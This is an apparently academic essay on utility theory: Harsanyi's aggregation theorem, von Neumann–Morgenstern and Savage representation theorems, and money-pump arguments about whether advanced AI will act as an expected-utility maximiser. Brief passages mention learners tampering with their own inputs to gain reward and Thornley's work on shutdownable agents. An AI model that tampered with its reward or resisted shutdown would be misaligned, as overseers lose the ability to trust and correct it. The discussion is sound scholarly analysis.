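Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had added up the wrong numbers. Harsanyi's theorem concerns numbers that represent preferences among gambles, and it does not show that they measure welfare.

Suppose that we can measure welfare directly, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that Ann's and Bob's vNM utilities are the square roots of their welfare. Ann is then indifferent between a welfare of 25 for sure and an even chance of 100 or 0, because both have an expected utility of 5. With equal weights, the sum of utilities is 5 + 5 = 10 if both have a welfare of 25, and 10 + 0 = 10 if one has 100 and the other has 0. All of Harsanyi's premises hold, but society is indifferent between a total welfare of 50 and a total of 100. This ranking fits prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, rather than utilitarianism.

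John Weymark developed the objection that vNM theory is ordinal, whereas utilitarianism needs cardinal utility (Weymark 2005, *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*). We could equally well represent Ann's preferences by the squares of her vNM utilities, if we describe her as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. Society's score would then no longer be a weighted sum of the individual numbers, although nobody's preferences would have changed.

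The missing premise is that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis in *Lessons from economics*. If it is true, Ann's gamble is worth 50 to her, not 25. Her vNM utility is then a positive affine transformation of her welfare, and adding people's utilities, measured in a common unit, ranks outcomes the same way as adding their welfare.

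Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight because it implies that one unit of benefit for sure is no better for you than an even chance of two units or none. Daniel Bernoulli showed that a sensible person need not be neutral about risks to money, but he still assumed neutrality about risks to the benefit money brings. *Expected utility*, a short history of the theory, describes the alternative favoured by the economist Maurice Allais, which has a cardinal utility for sure outcomes and a separate account of attitudes to uncertainty.

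Harsanyi's defence was that vNM utilities reveal how much importance people attach to their goals, not just their attitudes to risk. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled him, since von Neumann and Morgenstern defined their function only by preferences among gambles. But Broome also offers Harsanyi a better argument. Saying that one amount of welfare is larger than another plausibly means that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. If a middling outcome is better for Ann than an even chance of the best or the worst, then falling from the middle to the worst counts for more than rising from the middle to the best, so the fall is perhaps the larger change in her welfare.

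This argument is weak on its own, since the gamble might be worse for Ann simply because risk is bad. Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it by showing that the numbers used to weigh Ann's possible gains against her possible losses are also, apart from the choice of unit, the ones used to weigh her gains against Bob's losses. There is a reasonable case that a scale with both uses measures welfare, and a prioritarian who disagrees needs to propose a different one.

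Other scales need assumptions of their own. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one condition are as good as one year in a better one. If the answer is four, the worse condition scores a quarter as much. This method avoids gambles but assumes that welfare adds up over time. Another method is to ask how many people we would have to help in one way to do as much good as helping one person in another way. That assumes that welfare adds up across people, which is what Harsanyi was trying to prove.

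Fleurbaey and Mongin try to link vNM utility to welfare without assuming Bernoulli's hypothesis directly. They suppose that a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare can extend her ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, everyone's vNM utility must then be an affine function of their welfare.

The square-root example shows why. A utilitarian thinks that (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50) are equally good. If she also satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, she must rank them by a weighted sum of square roots. The first two are equal only if Ann and Bob have the same weight, but then (50, 50) scores about 14.1 and the others score 10. So no utilitarian can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions in a society where people's utilities are the square roots of their welfare. This answers Sen only if we are confident that such a utilitarian can exist.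 If Ann and Bob really are averse to risks to their welfare, a utilitarian has to override their unanimous preferences about some gambles or give up the axioms.

Greaves instead denies that Sen's question had a definite answer. Whether a cubic box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "twice as big" means twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. Greaves argues that "well-being" was probably like this before decision theory. People knew which lives were better, and could compare some differences roughly, but their usage did not pick out a single cardinal scale. On this view, Harsanyi was free to stipulate one, as a physicist may stipulate which of two quantities "mass" refers to, though he should have said that he was doing so.

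She thinks the vNM scale is a better candidate for a measure of welfare than a count of noticeable steps of pleasure or of firing neurons. The scale comes from judgements about how good gambles are for a person, so it must reflect how much a change matters, whereas a count of neurons might not.

Greaves's argument is a good defence of Harsanyi's right to call himself a utilitarian, but it gives up much of the original case for cardinal utility. Bentham and Edgeworth thought that amounts of welfare existed independently of anyone's preferences between gambles. If Greaves is right, those preferences determine the exact amounts, and "welfare" is a name for the resulting quantity.

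### Are reward-maximising agents utilitarians?

Utilitarians have to defend both measuring welfare and adding it across people. The ethicist Heather Roff makes the surprising argument that many AI agents take on these commitments just by maximising a number. In *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), she describes reinforcement learning as smuggling a "brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism" into AI. Hedonistic act utilitarianism judges each act by whether it produces the most pleasure.

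Roff's argument is roughly that a reinforcement learner evaluates its actions by the future reward it expects from them, just as a utilitarian judges acts by their consequences. Each needs a signal of what is good that does not presuppose a moral judgement, which is reward for the learner and pleasure and pain for the utilitarian. Both then maximise, so Roff concludes that they follow the same logic.

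She uses this to explain some familiar problems in AI safety. Critics have long complained that utilitarians may harm whatever their calculation leaves out, and learners similarly cause damage that their reward does not penalise. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experience you liked, to show that there is more to a good life than pleasure. Researchers have found that a learner able to tamper with its own inputs will likewise give itself rewarding ones.

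The parallel establishes less than Roff claims, because it leaves out other people. Her illustration of act utilitarianism is someone who jumps a queue because their time is worth more to them. Suppose this saves them five minutes and delays ten people by a minute each. A utilitarian who counts every minute equally compares 5 with 10 and stays in line. A robot that loses one unit of reward for each minute *it* waits will jump the queue, as an egoist would. A person who enters Nozick's machine when they could relieve suffering outside also behaves like an egoist. Roff acknowledges that the learner is "not a priori social" but treats this as a slight divergence, even though it is what separates selfishness from utilitarianism.

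The reward also does not have to represent anyone's pleasure. A designer can reward a program for winning at chess, or give it no reward except a penalty for each lie it tells. The second program would refuse to tell one lie to spare a thousand people pain, whereas Bentham's utilitarianism would favour telling it. Calling the agent hedonistic would also require evidence that reward feels good to it, which a number in a learning algorithm does not provide.

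Roff anticipates the reply that "utility" means different things in ethics and mathematics, and answers that the mathematical concept descends from Bentham's and has the same content. She is right about the origin, but economists spent decades removing pleasure from the concept, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's function represents preferences of any kind, including spiteful ones.

She is right that choosing a reward is a value judgement, and that an agent that maximises an incomplete objective can do great harm. But this is just as true of an agent that maximises paperclips, so it does not depend on the agent being a utilitarian.

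The charge does hold when a designer makes the objective a sum of people's utilities. For example, a controller might be able to heat only one of two flats during a power shortage. If heating Ann's flat would raise her utility by 6 and heating Bob's would raise his by 8, a controller that maximises the sum heats Bob's. Provided that these numbers measure welfare, the controller is trading one person's welfare against another's, and the old objections to utilitarianism apply to it. A designer who fits one reward model to many people's comparisons also has to combine their preferences, though comparisons alone are not amounts of welfare.

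Such a designer needs everything that Harsanyi needed. If the controller learned the utilities from choices among gambles, and Ann and Bob dislike risks to their welfare, it may sacrifice much total welfare for equality, though nobody intended this. The designer also needs a common unit for Ann's and Bob's utilities. Doubling all of Ann's utilities would turn her 6 into 12, and the controller would heat her flat instead of Bob's. The designer could make everyone's scale run from 0 to 1, but then someone with little at stake would count as much as someone in desperate need.

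## Utility derived from choices among gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the standard justification for cardinal utility by deriving it from an agent's preferences among lotteries. The derivation does not depend on welfare, so their theorem applies to a delivery robot as readily as to a person.

Pareto's followers doubted that a person's choices could reveal more than a ranking of her options. *Preference*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, argues that this doubt is a serious challenge even for people who reject the behaviourism behind it. Nobody's brain contains the numeral 5, so anyone who assigns a person's cup of tea a utility of 5 should be able to explain which facts about her the number represents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered that it represents the risks she would take.

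### The four axioms

Write A ≿ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B if it is indifferent. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The letters can stand for sure outcomes or for lotteries. Bowling and colleagues use them for lotteries over an artificial agent's histories, and state the vNM axioms as follows:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
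- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

The completeness axiom allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to lack a view on how they compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a rational person must be able to compare making two more people literate with helping two more people reach the age of sixty. But the axiom is easy to satisfy if preferences are only dispositions to choose, because a robot that has to take one of two routes will take one.

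An example of Broome's shows how someone's preferences might violate transitivity. Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would go to the mountains rather than stay at home, since staying would be cowardly. Broome's usual reply is that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. This makes Maurice's preferences consistent with transitivity, but if we could always redescribe outcomes this way, the axiom would rule out very few preferences.

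Bowling and colleagues explain the independence axiom with two coins that have the same bias. Tails wins chocolate with either coin, but heads wins an apple with the first and a banana with the second. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however small the chance of heads, because the prizes differ only on heads. The earlier agent that switched to the gamble because of an extra coin toss violates this axiom.

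Continuity implies that an agent would accept some small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, in exchange for a small improvement. Many people deny that they would risk death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. A mail-delivery robot with an absolute rule against risking an injury violates continuity, and it might never move in a building with people in it.

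Defenders of the axioms often argue that agents that violate them are vulnerable to money pumps, while critics reject some of the axioms. The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy all four.

### How preferences become numbers

The theorem has two parts. The existence part is that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that, for any lotteries P and Q,

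P ≿ Q if and only if EU(P) ≥ EU(Q),

where EU is the average of u weighted by the probabilities. The uniqueness part is that another function v can replace u in this formula if and only if v = au + b for some positive a.

The proof shows how to find the function. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, with A the best and C the worst, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Take any other outcome B, and offer the agent a choice between B for sure and a lottery between A and C. If the chance of A is close to 1, the agent will prefer the lottery, and if it is close to 0, the agent will prefer B. Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent at some chance in between. If B is as good as a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C, then u(B) = 0.8.

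Independence ensures that there is only one such number. Suppose one lottery gives A with probability 0.9, another gives A with probability 0.8, and both give C otherwise. We can think of both lotteries as giving A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.1. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, where the first gives A and the second gives C. Since the agent prefers A to C, independence requires it to prefer the first lottery, so B cannot be as good as both.

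It remains to show that the agent ranks every other lottery by its average utility. Suppose that another outcome, E, has a utility of 0.4, and consider an even chance of B or E. Independence allows us to replace B with the lottery that is exactly as good, a 0.8 chance of A, and to replace E with a 0.4 chance of A. The agent now faces a coin toss followed by a second draw, and its overall chance of A is

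0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

The original gamble is therefore exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of A, and 0.6 is also its expected utility. We can convert any lottery into a chance of A in the same way. Since the agent always prefers a larger chance of A, it prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

This argument assumes that the agent cares only about the overall chance of each outcome, not about the number of draws. *Preference* lists this as a fifth axiom, reduction of compound lotteries, whereas Bowling and colleagues build it into their definition of a lottery. An agent that enjoys the suspense of a second draw would violate this assumption.

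The scale can also extend beyond 0 and 1. If the agent prefers an outcome F to A, we can look for a lottery between F and C that is as good as A. If that lottery is an even chance, then 0.5 × u(F) = 1, so u(F) = 2. If G is worse than C, and C is as good as a 0.75 chance of A and a 0.25 chance of G, then 0.75 + 0.25 × u(G) = 0, so u(G) = −3.

The procedure assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and works out its utilities from what it would choose. This may look circular, but *Preference* describes it as applying the principle backwards, since we normally start with an agent's utilities and work out what it should choose.

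The procedure can still fail, so it tests whether an agent's preferences are consistent. In the example above, B has a utility of 0.8 and E has a utility of 0.4, so the agent should be indifferent between E for sure and an even chance of B or C. If it prefers E, no utility function fits its preferences, and they violate at least one of the axioms. A consistent agent automatically maximises expected utility, so the claim that it *ought* to do so reduces to the claim that its preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.

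### What the differences measure

An agent that only ranks lotteries also reveals how the gaps between outcomes compare. Let A, B, C and D now be any four outcomes, and suppose the agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. Then

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C),

and doubling both sides and rearranging gives

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

An agent that swaps the second gamble for the first has an even chance of gaining the difference in utility between A and B or losing the difference between C and D. If it is indifferent to the swap, the two differences must be equal. For example, if A, B, C and D have utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, both gambles average 0.6 and both differences are 0.3.

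Gambles with unequal chances can reveal other ratios between differences in utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a gamble that gives A with probability 1/3 and D otherwise, and one that gives B with probability 1/3 and C otherwise. Then the difference in utility between A and B is twice that between C and D. Bowling and colleagues use this method to state a condition on how rewards add up over time without mentioning utilities.

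After the war, economists argued about whether this made utility cardinal again. Baccelli and Mongin think many of them missed a distinction. The agent's preferences are just a ranking of lotteries, so any increasing transformation of expected utility represents them equally well. For example, we can exponentiate the expected utilities without changing the ranking, or square them if none are negative.

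Suppose, as before, that the best outcome has a utility of 1, the middle one 0.8 and the worst 0. The middle outcome then has an expected utility of 0.8, and a coin toss between the other two has 0.5. Squaring these scores gives 0.64 and 0.25, so the agent still chooses the middle outcome. But the squared scores of the three sure outcomes are 1, 0.64 and 0. The gap between the middle and worst outcomes was four times the gap between the best and middle ones, and is now less than twice as large. To rank lotteries with the new scores, we have to average the square roots of the outcomes' scores, as in Weymark's objection to Harsanyi. This formula is awkward, but the agent's preferences are not evidence against it.

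Baccelli and Mongin therefore call the vNM function relatively cardinal. It is unique up to a positive affine transformation only if we represent preferences by averages. An absolutely cardinal function would have the same uniqueness without this restriction, and the theorem does not provide one. However, economists who concluded that vNM utility was merely ordinal were also wrong. If it were, we could apply any increasing transformation to it before averaging without changing the agent's choices, but such transformations often do change them.

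The qualification makes little difference to a designer who has already decided to build an agent that averages utilities, because replacing utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 with 1, 0.64 and 0 would make such an agent accept more gambles. It matters more to someone who wants to treat the gaps between utilities as facts about the agent that are independent of its attitude to gambles.

When utilities are derived from an agent's choices among lotteries, the differences between them express its attitude to risk, not how strongly it prefers one outcome to another. Baccelli and Mongin credit the argument for this to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 discussion. The utilities get their meaning from the axioms used to derive them, which are about which lotteries the agent prefers and don't mention strength of preference.

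Suppose two travellers both like Cardiff more than Amsterdam, and like Bangkok exactly halfway between the two. The first is cautious and would give up Bangkok only for a lottery with at least a 75% chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise. The second needs only a 50% chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok has a vNM utility of 0.75 for the first traveller and 0.5 for the second, even though they feel the same way about the three cities.

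The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the same kind of gamble to measure how desirable Bangkok is, but acknowledges that this presumes a lottery's desirability is the average desirability of its prizes. It then turns to the vNM theorem to justify averaging. The theorem shows that a consistent agent maximises the average of some quantity, but not that this quantity is desirability, as the cautious traveller illustrates. In its version of the argument for maximising expected utility, *Preference* states as a separate premise that the function in the theorem is the agent's true utility function.

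Luce and Raiffa's argument does not refute this premise. Someone could add axioms that connect preferences between gambles to strength of preference. Baccelli and Mongin note that other researchers have worked out which axioms would be needed, but leave open whether they are plausible. One could also ask the travellers to compare the differences directly. Without such additions, the theorem supports only the interpretation in terms of risk.

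According to *Expected utility*, Savage similarly warned readers in 1954 not to confuse the new function with the old notion of utility for riskless choices, which he considered almost obsolete. Three years earlier, the economist Kenneth Arrow had called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". But the confusion is hard to avoid, even in game theory. The decision theorist Peter Wakker observed that game theory also uses the function that represents a player's choices among gambles as a unit of exchange between players. He thought this use was as disputable as using the function to measure welfare.

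### Agents that must form their own beliefs

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities were known, as they are in a fair lottery, but in most decisions they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but still has to judge how well they apply to the day of her climb. Similarly, the designer of a delivery robot can't program in the probability that it will fall on the stairs of an unfamiliar building.

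An agent's utilities are harder to infer from its choices when the probabilities are the agent's own. A robot that avoids the stairs may assign a high probability to a fall, or it may assign a fall a very low utility. A 10% chance of losing 100 units of utility and a 50% chance of losing 20 have the same effect on its decision. Richard Bradley's (2004) *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* describes the problem as separating what beliefs and desires each contribute to choices.

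The philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a solution in 1926, almost two decades before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. He started by looking for a proposition N that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as that the number of stars is even. Suppose the agent prefers prize a to prize b, but is indifferent between these two bets:

- a if N is true, b if it is false
- b if N is true, a if it is false

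If the agent thought N was more likely than not, it would prefer the first bet, and if it thought N was less likely than not, it would prefer the second. Since it is indifferent between them, its degree of belief in N must be ½, so Ramsey could use N in place of a fair coin. If the agent is indifferent between a third prize and either bet, that prize's utility is halfway between those of a and b. Ramsey could measure the utilities of the remaining prizes by repeating this step with other pairs.

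With the utilities in hand, he could measure the agent's other beliefs. Suppose it is indifferent between a sure outcome x and a bet that pays y if some proposition X is true and z if it is false. Then its degree of belief in X is

P(X) = (u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z)).

For example, a robot might be indifferent between a long route worth 0.8 and a short route worth 1 if the corridor is clear and 0 if it is blocked. Its degree of belief that the corridor is clear is then 0.8.

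Finding a suitable N is harder than it looks. Baccelli and Mongin describe a 1957 experiment by Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel, in which people seemed to prefer heads to tails and odd numbers to even ones, so the experimenters made a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. This let them measure people's utilities for gaining or losing a few cents, but the results did not settle whether people maximise expected utility.

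Savage's theorem does not require us to find such a proposition first. It starts from preferences among acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome unless some event occurs, that shared outcome should not affect which act the agent prefers. He also required the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Having an umbrella is therefore a poor choice of outcome, since it is more useful in the rain, but a comfortable stroll is a reasonable one.

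If an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, there is a single probability function P, and a utility function u that is fixed except for its zero and unit, such that the agent ranks each act f by

U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where s ranges over the states. The agent therefore behaves as if it had beliefs that obey the laws of probability, as well as a cardinal utility function. This makes it natural to design the two parts separately. One part of a robot can estimate how likely the corridor is to be blocked, another can score the outcomes, and neither needs to know how the other works.

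But the separation gives unique probabilities only if we assume that prizes are worth the same in every state, just as the vNM utility is cardinal only if we assume averaging. Suppose an agent thinks that rain has a probability of 1/3, and every difference between prizes matters twice as much to it in the rain. It will be indifferent between staking a prize on rain and on dry weather, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. It still ranks the prizes in the same way in both states, so it can satisfy Savage's axioms, and his method will assign rain a probability of 1/2. Someone who inferred a robot's beliefs from its choices could infer the wrong probabilities in this way without noticing any inconsistency.

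*Preference* also questions whether rationality requires everything these theorems assume. An agent can be rational even if there is no proposition that it neither cares about nor considers more likely than not. Savage's acts include every assignment of outcomes to states, so the agent must have a view about an act that gives it a miserable wet stroll even when it does not rain. Offering people the required choices can also change their beliefs. If someone offered you a gamble that yields peace in Syria when the number of stars is even and the ability to play the piano otherwise, you would learn that you were about to get one of the two. An AI system might conclude from such an offer that someone was testing it.

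An agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be badly wrong about the world. For example, a robot could satisfy them while being certain that every staircase is a ramp. Satisfying the axioms ensures that an agent's beliefs are consistent with each other, but their accuracy depends on other things, such as good sensors and a sensible way of learning from sensor data.

### Which outcomes, and how much risk

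The theorems give even less guidance about which utilities an agent should have. If an agent with utility function u satisfies the vNM axioms, so does an agent with the opposite preferences, whose utility function is −u. A robot that wants to deliver the mail and a robot that wants to shred it can be equally rational by this standard. The axioms also permit a robot to care about its owner, about itself, or only about the number of paperclips in the building.

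The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not determine how curved an agent's utility function is. Consider three agents that prefer more coins to fewer, with utilities equal to the number of coins, its square root and its square. The first agent values an even chance of 100 coins or nothing at 50 coins, the second at 25 and the third at about 71. All three satisfy the axioms and rank sums of money in the same order, but they would manage investments very differently.

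A designer could ask the robot's owner to choose among gambles and have the robot copy her choices. If her choices are consistent, the theorem guarantees that a single utility scale will fit them, but it does not guarantee that her attitude to risk is a good one for the robot to have.

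## Whether agents that break the axioms can be exploited

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to expect that an AI system will satisfy its axioms. A well-known argument in AI safety is that someone can exploit an agent that breaks the axioms with a money pump, a series of trades that the agent will accept one at a time but that together leave it with a sure loss. On this argument, highly capable agents are unlikely to lose resources this way, so we should expect them to act as if they maximise expected utility.

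*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as economic utility functions. Omohundro claims that a system's preferences can always be represented this way unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in essays from 2015 and 2019. He thinks a family of theorems all point to the conclusion that if an agent isn't visibly defeating its own ends, we can describe it as having consistent probabilities and utilities. One of his examples of self-defeating behaviour is paying someone a cent to throw a switch and then another cent to throw it back.

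### Cyclic preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the strongest modern version of the argument. It begins with an academic in 1955 who is considering three contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

Suppose an academic is choosing among three contracts. A has the most prestige and the lowest salary, C has the least prestige and the highest salary, and B is in between on both. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige lowers her salary only a little. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in salary is then large enough to outweigh prestige. She starts with A. The dean offers her C for a bribe of $20, then B for another $20, then A for another $20. She accepts all three offers and ends up with her original contract, $60 poorer,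 and the dean can repeat the offers.

If she knows what the dean is planning, she can avoid this. She can predict that she would pay to go from B back to A, so she should stop once she has C. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean now makes up to three, and stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay $20.
2. Exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. Exchange A for C, free of charge.

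If she refuses them all, she keeps A and pays nothing. She works backwards from the last offer, which she would accept because she prefers C to A. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between getting B and paying $20 to keep A. If she would give up $20 to have A rather than B, she pays the dean for a contract she already has. Her foresight no longer protects her, and Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers could cost her over a million dollars, if small changes in her wealth don't affect her preferences among the contracts.

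She might instead decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to it. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly objects that an agent could look at the whole sequence of offers before choosing anything. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer comes, she prefers C, so sticking to her plan means choosing the contract she likes less. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C, she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, and the argument has succeeded in showing that something was wrong with them.

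### Violations of independence

The agent that scores a gamble halfway between its average and worst payoffs prefers a sure 4 coins to an even chance of 10 coins or nothing. But if it gets its pick only when an earlier coin toss lands heads, and gets nothing on tails, it prefers the gamble, which then scores 1.25 while the 4 coins score 1.

Suppose the agent has a ticket that pays 4 coins if the first toss lands heads. A trader offers, for a fee of 0.1 coins, to replace the 4 coins with the gamble. This raises the agent's score from 1 to 1.15, so the agent pays if it considers only this offer. If the toss then lands heads, the trader offers the 4 coins back for another 0.1, and the agent pays again. Compared with keeping its original ticket, the agent has lost 0.2 coins if the toss lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails. This is much like paying to have Yudkowsky's switch thrown and then thrown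 back.

An agent that looked ahead would not pay the first fee, because it would know that it was going to switch back. Gustafsson's version of the pump works even on this agent. The agent starts with the ticket for the gamble, and the trader offers to go away for 0.1 coins. If the agent refuses and the first toss lands heads, the trader will offer it 4 coins in place of the gamble, at no charge. The agent knows that it would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to having a ticket for the 4 coins, which scores 1. Paying the fee and keeping the gamble scores 1.15, so the agent pays. If it had refused both offers, it would have had the same gamble and 0.1 coins more, however the tosses landed.

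An agent that satisfies independence can't be exploited by such schemes. The blog post *Money pumping* sketches the proof. Suppose a coin toss determines what the agent gets from each of two gambles. If the agent prefers the second gamble, independence implies that it must prefer the second gamble's outcome to the first's on heads, on tails, or on both. So a trade the agent wants to make can't leave it worse off on both heads and tails.

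In *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the approach to agents that treat unknown odds differently from known ones. For example, an agent might prefer betting on a fair coin to betting on a coin whose bias it doesn't know. Elga and Gustafsson argue that, under very general conditions, any such agent is vulnerable to a money pump.

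Continuity is the axiom for which Gustafsson has no true money pump, and he calls his argument for it "almost a money-pump argument". The mail robot described earlier, with its absolute rule against risking an injury, would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of injuring someone, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. This may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because the robot gets a reduction in risk for its penny. The lack of a true money pump matters for cardinal utility because an agent that violates continuity can't be represented as maximizing an average of ordinary numbers on a single scale.

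### Incomplete preferences

The most disputed axiom is completeness. An agent violates it by having what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, which means that it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. A small bonus helps to tell a gap from indifference. If you are indifferent between two $10 notes, you will take whichever comes with an extra dollar. But a curator who can't compare a vase with a manuscript may still be unable to when the vase comes with an extra $100.

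Suppose an AI agent with the curator's preferences trades for a museum that owns the vase. A dealer offers the manuscript for the vase. The agent doesn't consider the manuscript worse, so it may accept. The dealer then offers the vase back for the manuscript and $100. The agent has no preference between keeping the manuscript and having the vase with $100 less, so it may accept again. If it does, the museum has its vase back and is $100 poorer.

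But the agent may also refuse either trade, so the dealer can't rely on this scheme. Gustafsson constructs a longer one in which a cautious agent has to pay. Again, the dealer stops as soon as the agent accepts an offer, and the museum keeps its vase for free if the agent refuses them all:

1. Keep the vase and pay $100.
2. Keep the vase and pay $200.
3. Exchange the vase for the manuscript.
4. Exchange the vase for the manuscript and pay $100.

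The agent has no preference about the fourth offer, so it might accept. At the third offer, it can have the manuscript for free. If it refuses, it risks paying $100 for the manuscript later, and refusing can't lead to anything it prefers to the free manuscript. So it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between the manuscript and the vase less $200, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a loss of $200 and again can't lead to anything the agent prefers, so it accepts and pays $100 to keep a vase that it could have kept for nothing.

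Both schemes assume that the agent ignores what it has already turned down. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley's objection that the agent could instead follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the first scheme, it gave up the vase for the manuscript, so it refuses the vase less $100 and keeps the manuscript. In the second, if it refuses to pay $100 to keep the vase, it will also refuse to pay $200. If it then turns down the free manuscript, it won't pay $100 for the manuscript later. The museum always ends up with either the vase or the manuscript, and with all its money.

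This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as it knows which offers are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it turned down X to choose between Y and Z later, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The agent would have to act against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept X. The academic, by contrast, strictly prefers C to A at the last offer, so a rule that made her keep A would go against her preference.

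Gustafsson considers a similar policy and doubts that rationality requires it. Once the vase is gone, the fact that the museum could have kept it is a sunk cost, so he sees nothing irrational in taking the vase less $100. He may be right, but that doesn't show that an AI agent would take that deal. A designer who wants to build an agent with incomplete preferences only needs the policy to be rationally permissible.

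Thornley concluded more broadly that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing strategies that are worse by their own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems derive utilities from axioms and are not about losses. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than some alternative in at least one case and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they need further assumptions, such as that the agent ignores options it has already turned down.

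Much of Gustafsson's case depends on completeness, which he assumes in his arguments for transitivity and for the version of independence that the theorem needs. If we reject completeness, the money pumps still work against the academic and the agent with the coin tosses, but ruling out cycles and reversals like theirs isn't enough to derive a utility function.

### Does the rule make preferences complete in practice?

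Some critics replied that Thornley was using too narrow a definition of "coherence theorem", which is mostly a dispute about words. Another reply was that when the agent has no preference between two options, an exploiter can trade it from either one to the other, because it won't refuse. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule does refuse a trade that would complete a losing series.

A better reply is that the rule makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. After it has swapped the vase for the manuscript, it refuses to swap back if that would leave it with the vase and $100 less than it started with. It would also refuse if it were indifferent between the two objects. The longer it remembers what it has turned down, the more of its later choices the rule restricts.

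I think this is only partly right, because the resemblance depends on the agent's past. Among new copies of the agent that haven't turned anything down yet, one may choose the vase less $100 over the manuscript, and another may choose the manuscript less $100 over the vase. No complete ranking allows both choices. It would have to place the vase less $100 at least as high as the manuscript, the manuscript above the manuscript less $100, and the manuscript less $100 at least as high as the vase. The vase less $100 would then rank above the vase alone. So even if a complete ranking fits each copy's record, we can't use one ranking, let alone one cardinal utility function, to predict what all the copies will do.

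Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how advanced AI will behave. He takes Thornley to be asking instead whether such AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design agents that humans can shut down. It is unclear how well his rule would work when the agent doesn't know every offer in advance, as it does in these examples. Suppose the manuscript burns after the swap, and the museum can either buy back the vase for $100 or have neither object. Both options are worse than the vase it gave up, so the rule as stated forbids both. A practical version would need an exception for bad luck that a dealer couldn't exploit.

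### Whether training removes exploitable preferences

Gustafsson argues that exploitable preferences are irrational, but he doesn't defend the prediction that advanced AI won't have them. He thinks that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you happen to face, so a possible exploiter is enough for his argument. He explicitly does not try to show that money pumps are likely or that avoiding cyclic preferences is useful. The prediction about AI would require showing something like this, because training and competition can only remove flaws that affect how well a system does.

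Bales reconstructs the argument for the prediction using three premises. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to humans'.

- **Exploitability:** for each axiom, there is a money pump against agents that violate it.
- **Avoidance:** AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- **Informativeness:** knowing that AGI will act as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

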